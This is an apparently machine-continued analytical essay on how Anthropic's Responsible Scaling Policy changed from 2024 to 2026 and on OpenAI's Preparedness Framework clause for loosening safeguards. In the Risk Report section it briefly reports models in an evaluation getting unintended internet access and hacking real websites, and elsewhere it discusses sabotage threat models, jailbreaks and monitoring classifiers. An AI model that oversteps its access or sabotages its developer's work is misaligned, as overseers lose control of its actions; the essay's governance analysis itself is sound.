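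Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, since US reactor operators can generally extend a test interval by a quarter, which would be about three weeks here. The missing techniques matter more because a model tested without them looks less capable than it is, so the test may not show that it has crossed a threshold. The missing buffer also undermined the case for treating a fourfold gap between tests as safe.

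Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to disclose these lapses, and the disclosure gave readers a rare view of how a company had followed its own rule. But in three of the four cases, the new policy relaxed or removed the requirement involved. Anthropic doubled the testing interval and dropped both the fixed tests and the numerical buffer. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps systematically.

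### What changed across three revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog, up to the July 2026 version, that gives a reason for each major change. These are the main differences between versions 1.0 and 2.2.

| Revision | Earlier rule | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Passing half the autonomy tasks requires ASL-3 | Similar ability requires more tests and preparation | Looser |
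| | No threshold for automating AI research | Automating a junior researcher's job, or dramatically speeding up AI progress, requires at least ASL-3 security | Tighter |
| | Tests fixed in advance decide the level | Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below each threshold | Mixed |
| | Tests at least every three months | Tests at least every six months | Looser |
| | Sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of future ability | Looser |
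| | ASL-3 security makes theft expensive even for states | State attacks aimed specifically at Anthropic are out of scope | Looser |
| | No outside review of compliance | Outside review of procedures about once a year | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic defines ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds whenever it upgrades safeguards | Looser |
| | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | New threshold, expected to require ASL-4 | Tighter |
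| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most threats from insiders | Insiders with access to systems that process the weights are out of scope | Looser |

By this count, six changes loosened the policy, three tightened it and one did both. The totals depend on how one divides the changes, and some changes matter much more than others.

### October 2024: from fixed tests to an argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour programming tasks would no longer automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out the threats, and no longer believed that this level of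 ability required ASL-3.

On 22 October, a week after the revision, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The timing fits the suspicion of the policy's critics that the company moves its thresholds when its models get close to them. But Anthropic's reason for the revision is also plausible, because one of the five original tasks was to add a feature to a common web-programming tool, which is ordinary work for a coding assistant and weak evidence of whether a model could survive on its own.

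The revision also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The new threshold covered a serious risk that version 1.0 had mentioned only in its early thoughts about ASL-4, but it was much harder to reach than the autonomy threshold it replaced.

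The change from fixed tests to an "affirmative case" had the largest effect. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new version required the company to write a report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold. The report had to cover the most likely routes to harm and the results of tests on versions of the model without safety training. It also had to estimate what a realistic attacker could get from the model and how much better the model might soon become.

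If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, NRC managers presumed that the reactor complied until someone found a leak. A company that must prove a model safe has a reason to test it thoroughly, because weak evidence leads to stricter safeguards.

The rule's weakness is that it sets no number for "far enough". An outsider could in principle check whether a model had passed three tasks out of five, but would find it much harder to check a judgement that draws on many kinds of evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement, so critics argue that the rule depends on what Anthropic's leaders consider reasonable.

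Anthropic extended the testing interval because the three-month deadline had led teams to test often rather than well. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Both reasons are credible, but the revised policy still called for testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute. That rule is safe only if the tests give warning more than a fourfold increase ahead of the capability threshold, and Anthropic no longer had to show that they would.

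The new version also gave Anthropic more options if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If such measures were impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, although it expected this to be rare. It would pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

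### March 2025: the duty to define the next level

Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the promise added unnecessary complexity because dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. Instead, Anthropic would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

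The next major release was Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025. Anthropic trained the model on web data up to March 2025, so the company probably dropped the promise at about the time it was training the first model the promise would have covered.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that the current version defined thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed warning tests, which the policy still lacked. The article noted that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not plainly mention the change, although a linked document did.

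Version 2.1 of the policy added a threshold called CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if, for example, it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic checked Opus 4 against this threshold and announced that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. But the policy did not specify which test results would count as crossing the threshold, and it left most of the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

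The 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to define the next level's tests before it had a model that might fail them. Dropping the promise removes part of the benefit of setting a rule in advance, because the company can define the tests when a finished model is ready for release.

When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could retreat from it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson pointed to the procedure for changing the policy, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. This procedure makes a careless change less likely, but it gives no one outside the company the power to refuse one.

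### 14 May 2025: which insiders count

Version 2.2 changed a single footnote about who might steal a model's weights. Under the October 2024 text, ASL-3 security had to deal with "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and defined them by access instead of skill. Anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, counted as sophisticated.

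Anthropic called this a minor revision in its public summary and gave a reason in the changelog for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, the main danger was that large numbers of people would get answers from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. For the AI research threshold, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require theft.

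Critics objected that Anthropic did not explain what counted as a system that processes weights or how many people had access to one, and that the definition might cover a large share of its technical staff. They also argued that organised criminals, whom the standard still had to keep out, often break in through an employee's account. Hardware keys and device checks work better against a hacker using a stolen account than against a dishonest employee, but a system that cannot withstand a dishonest employee is harder to defend against such a hacker.

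A thief might also want the weights for commercial reasons and later let them spread, which would give many people a model without safeguards. A similar objection applies to the argument about AI research, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. Anthropic's own 2023 policy suggested that the value of stolen weights to a malicious AI programme might justify ASL-4.

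Anthropic's reasoning is therefore fairly strong when applied to novices seeking weapons advice in 2025 and weaker when applied to models that can do a researcher's job, but the amendment applied the same exclusion to both.

### 22 May 2025: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, CBRN-3. A model crosses CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This help is measured against what they could do using the online resources available in 2023, with funding and up to a year to work.

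Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models in internal tests at advising novices on producing biological weapons, Obsolete reported. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which was enough to require ASL-3 under the October 2024 rule. The company called the move precautionary and provisional.

The safeguards against misuse centred on Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous information about weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. According to its report on these safeguards, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards, and some users can have access without the blocking. The company also paid outsiders to find and report jailbreaks.

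To protect its model weights, Anthropic required two people to authorise certain actions, controlled which software could run on staff computers, and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, explains that the last measure is meant to stop anyone from stealing the full set of weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them over a slow connection would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

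Anthropic described the extra computation required by the classifiers as moderate. It expected in its policy that ASL-3 would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It reserved the right to switch off the measures if it later established that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The rule worked in this case. Anthropic followed the provision for cases of doubt that it had written seven months earlier, and applied the stricter level only to Opus 4. Its evidence was uncertain and no US law required the safeguards, so it could easily have avoided them by arguing that the model was probably still below the threshold.

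The policy had also made Anthropic prepare safeguards before it needed them, an effect Karnofsky had hoped if-then commitments would have. The company was already working on ASL-3 measures in 2023, and in October 2024 it published plans for classifiers, monitoring and tighter control of the weights. It put much of this in place for Opus 4.

The release was a limited test, however, because the rule changed what people did but nothing had to stop, as when a reactor crew repairs a diesel generator within the 72 hours allowed. The release did not show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model for months if the classifiers had failed, and it did not test the promise to pause training, which the company withdrew in February 2026.

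### The amendment beside the activation

The insider amendment makes it harder to judge how fully Anthropic followed the rule. The company changed the security standard eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. It may have lowered the standard because its security fell short of the old text. Or staff may have found, while preparing to apply the standard for the first time, that the old wording required protection that did little to reduce the risk.

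The October 2024 plans give some support to both. Anthropic intended to replace standing high-level access to the weights with temporary access, granted on request with a colleague's approval. That would improve security. But the May amendment excluded everyone who could make such a request, so the new standard no longer covered the people this control was meant to restrain.

The date of Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 also matters. If the company concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out CBRN-3, the stricter text applied for a time, and Anthropic had to meet that text's security requirements or use temporary measures that were just as good. Outsiders could not tell at the time which it had done, if either.

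The amendment did not affect the rules on misuse. Anthropic met those rules under the October 2024 text, and it said jailbreaks were a more likely route to mass misuse than theft of the weights. There is therefore good evidence that the rule held for the classifiers, but much weaker evidence that it held for the protection of the weights.

The change also resembles the extensions at Palo Verde, where the owner asked for a longer deadline once it knew how long the repair would take. By mid-May 2025, Anthropic was also in a good position to know which standard its security could meet. But the NRC had to assess Palo Verde's request, and its staff could file formal dissents that later became public. Anthropic's board approved the new footnote, and the company published one paragraph of reasons. That paragraph did not say how many employees the new definition excluded, which was the number that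 would have helped most.

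## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: the unilateral pause commitment withdrawn

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, withdrew that promise. The company now commits to delaying its work in only two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing and require a model that meets the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic redefined that threshold in April and again in July, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

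### One column for Anthropic, another for the industry

The new policy sets four capability thresholds. For each one, it lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
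| A model can help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require much stronger security |
| A company relies on a model so heavily that the model could plausibly commit sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that models will not commit such sabotage |
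| A model can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams | Pursue projects on security, monitoring, alignment testing and jailbreaks, and report on them | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the model itself |

Version 3.0 uses AI Safety Levels only to describe protections that Anthropic already has. For future models, a developer would have to argue that the risk is low but could choose how to keep it low. However, this requirement is in the industry column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first weapons threshold and for sabotage, but offers no guarantee for automated research.

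*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists the commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do. These commitments become less specific as models become more capable. At the weapons thresholds, Anthropic commits to specific protections, including classifiers and access controls. At the sabotage threshold, it commits to describing its models and its monitoring. At the automated-research threshold, it commits to pursuing goals it sets for itself.

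Those goals appear in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic calls them public goals instead of hard commitments. It can change them, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as its outside bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company did this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties the company had run since April. Another goal, to launch ambitious security research projects, was met by April. The jailbreak goal is the better test of progress, because a company can launch a project without knowing whether it will work.

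Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The policy allows Anthropic to continue when the risk is high, but the company has promised to acknowledge that risk publicly.

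### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the remaining commitments to delay. It uses the term "highly capable" for a model that meets the automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
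| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk. Delay development and deployment until it can. |
| **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay. |

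If Anthropic has a highly capable model, is a year ahead of its nearest rival, and cannot show that the risk is contained, it has to wait. That duty ends if the rival catches up after eight months, even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before. It probably never applies if the rival was only two months behind at the start.

Suppose three rivals have highly capable models. If all three can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot match them, it has to wait until it can. Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one of the three is careless, or if it cannot tell how careful the rivals are.

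A model below the automated-research threshold does not trigger either delay. For example, a model could help an expert team design a new pandemic weapon without speeding up AI research enough to count as highly capable. Anthropic would still have to protect it to at least the ASL-3 standard, so releasing it without classifiers would breach the policy. But the policy would not require Anthropic to wait for the stronger security the company recommends to the industry.

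The rewrite changed the default from stopping to continuing. Anthropic previously had to stop if it lacked a required safeguard, unless it invoked an exception for a reckless rival. Under Appendix A, it may continue unless it has good evidence about its rivals, and it warns in the appendix that in many cases it will not have enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company could still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, so the new wording describes its intentions without adding a duty.

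### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The one that paused also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others build them. A policy based only on the risk from Anthropic's own models could therefore require a pause that leaves the world less safe.

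Anthropic's second argument is that it could not measure risk clearly enough to persuade others to act. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince governments and other companies. Anthropic found instead that models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had applied stricter safeguards when in doubt, but uncertain evidence gave others little reason to do the same. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

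Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND considered such protection "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It preferred to rewrite the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

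Anthropic kept what it thought had worked. The old policy had pushed staff to build the ASL-3 classifiers, at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. The Roadmap is meant to keep pushing staff by setting goals that one company can reach alone.

Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, defended the rewrite on the day of its release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself, not Anthropic. He expected some people to be upset that the policy had lost its "binding ourselves to the mast" feel. But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

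### The critics' case

Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding, and that people judged the company partly on that basis. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression. The policy's first version encouraged that impression with its promise to budget for a pause. Anyone who read the amendment procedure would have known that the board could change the promise, but a commitment to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it once a pause looks likely.

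The timing of the rewrite adds to the suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks earlier, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It also said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If a later model had crossed the threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic's wish to restructure the policy before reaching higher levels could explain the timing, but so could a wish to avoid a burdensome obligation.

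Critics can also point out that the old policy already had an exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic acknowledges in Version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, had not yet arisen. It could have kept the promise and used the exception if necessary. Using the exception would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

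Anthropic's best answer is that the exception would not have helped if no single company could build the required safeguards. But a stopping rule exists partly for that case, as METR recognised in 2023 when it raised the possibility of an indefinite pause. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model needed protection that nobody could provide.

The dispute is then about whether one company's pause would reduce the danger. If rivals would build the same model three months later anyway, a pause would gain the world little time and reduce Anthropic's influence. If a pause by a leading developer led governments to act or competitors to slow down, it could be worth far more. Anthropic had evidence that ambiguous test results did not persuade others, but it had no comparable evidence about how they would respond to a pause, because it had never stopped work on a leading model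 for lack of safeguards.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. It followed its own procedure for amending the policy and explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. There is also no evidence that it had already trained a model that the old policy prohibited. But version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment to stop if it could not keep a model's risk below its threshold, because the new policy lets the company pass its own thresholds without meeting the safety standard it recommends for them.

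### Three definitions of automated research

The automated-research threshold now determines when Appendix A can apply and when an outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report. Anthropic defined it three times in less than five months.

In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, version 3.1 provided two ways to meet it:

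- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automation was a substantial cause, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

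Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the second route harder. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas the April text required only that it be possible.

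Suppose, for example, that before AI helped with research, the fastest progress was equivalent to a 9-fold increase in effective compute each year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Now suppose chips become scarce and progress without AI would fall to 3-fold a year, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold.

The April definition compares progress with a 3-fold rate. Two years of growth at that rate is 3 × 3, or 9-fold, so AI has doubled the rate of progress and Anthropic has met the numerical test. The July definition also requires progress to reach 81-fold, far more than 9-fold. The February definition would give the same result as July's if progress from 2018 to 2024 had also been 9-fold a year.

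Anthropic changed the definition because of cases like this one. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, overall progress may stay steady. That is a sound reason for the July test. But the April test detected that half of the progress in the example (measured in doublings) now comes from AI, which also matters because progress could accelerate quickly if chips became plentiful again.

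In the April revision, Anthropic explained that the February threshold meant a doubling of progress, though people could have read it as a doubling of researchers' productivity. The difference was large for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published the same month. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on that card, explains that a productivity gain of about fourfold would not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns. That gain would be well over the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected. Anthropic's reading fits the February text better, since the text refers to "AI progress", but the company clarified it just as the distinction began to matter. According to the same notes, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

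By the summer, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Webull's report on the August Risk Report. Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. If so, Anthropic would not have met even the April definition, and the July change did not decide the outcome.

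The July change still took effect only a week before that report's cut-off date of 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new wording on research acceptable but objects to the habit of revising thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the event. He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to loosen its rules, since otherwise it would never write strict ones. But he wants a much stricter standard for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks companies should make some real sacrifices to keep a rule even when it has come to look foolish.

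In May, version 3.3 had also redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a capable team. The new one requires a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Version 3.3 also lowered the scale of harm needed to meet the threshold, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse. Mowshowitz worries that the new threshold covers only one route to a weapon.

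Some other revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, but it also allowed the company to share fully unredacted reports with as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see them. Anthropic had described employees who read the full reports as a check on misleading redactions, and this change may reduce the number who can act as one.

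### What the Risk Reports disclosed

The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, concluded that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

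The second report, published in August, disclosed more serious problems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

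Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Of the May 2025 safeguards, the classifiers were the ones with the best evidence that Anthropic had kept to its rule. The length of the gap suggests that the company was worse at checking its safeguards than at introducing them.

The report revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest released Anthropic model the report covered. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally and, according to Axios, was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from its misuse but does little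 about the risk that AI will speed up the company's own research.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. The old policy had not required regular reports of this kind. Under the weaker policy, the public learned more about how well Anthropic's safeguards were working.

Outsiders reviewed parts of the August report too. The policy did not require this because Anthropic considered its models below the automated-research threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

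METR had much greater access for its work on research automation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

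A fuller METR study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of exactly 2, however carefully the company defines it.

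Outsiders cannot examine much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. A detailed account of how AI accelerates research could indeed help rivals do the same, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence as well as Anthropic's.

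### November 2026: the threshold met

Anthropic announced in a prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

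A day before the last filing, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on the progress it expects. Waiting for measurements would mean acting late, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished. But Anthropic has not published its forecast, so outsiders cannot check it. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected.

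The announcement did not by itself trigger a delay under Appendix A. Anthropic would need to have a highly capable model, or be about to have one. It would also need either clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, which is hard to obtain when several companies are building models of similar ability, or strong evidence that every close competitor had its risks under control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written the same month, Anthropic's chief executive called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely (Amodei, 2026).

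Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Under its plan, it should keep comprehensive records of its AI development, use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' alignment. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, Anthropic will have to give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and let the reviewer publish its criticisms.

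## Clauses that let a developer loosen safeguards when rivals do

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay its work depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct on 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic adopted these duties. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first meet four conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

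### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tries to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. One at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

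OpenAI must not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

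### Who checks the four conditions

OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements". The framework limits any adjustment to the capability area where the rival has been careless. For example, a rival's release of a hacking model without safeguards would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If the rival has released the model, OpenAI and outsiders can test what it can do and how easily it gives dangerous answers. But some safeguards are hard to see from outside, such as monitoring that leads the rival to ban a user later. The announcement mentions only releases, but the framework also covers unreleased systems, which are much harder to check.

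Developers' written safeguards are also hard to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests, and whether they include measures as drastic as deleting a model's weights.

OpenAI must also assess that lowering its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", but it gives no number for "meaningfully". At Davis-Besse, GAO and Steven Long could measure the NRC's decision against the agency's numerical guideline on added risk. Critics of a decision by OpenAI would have only the company's own account of why the increase was too small to matter.

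OpenAI has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Outsiders can easily check whether it has made an announcement, but they may not notice if it lowers its safeguards without one. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, welcomes the requirement but thinks OpenAI should also have to name the other company and explain what that company is doing that OpenAI had promised not to do.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. OpenAI does not specify who would receive the information or whether they could dispute the claim. It may also be unclear whose safeguards are more protective. For example, OpenAI might block more dangerous questions while its rival verifies users' identities more carefully. Each company could then call its own safeguards stronger and cite the other's as a reason to loosen them. To prevent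 this, Mowshowitz suggests requiring a trusted third party to judge that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that OpenAI has every protection the rival has and more.

The clause has no expiry date. It does not require OpenAI to restore its earlier safeguards if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model.

OpenAI may also be able to take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help. OpenAI does not make clear whether that would count as an adjustment it has to announce.

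### What else OpenAI changed

The previous version of the framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk, but that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

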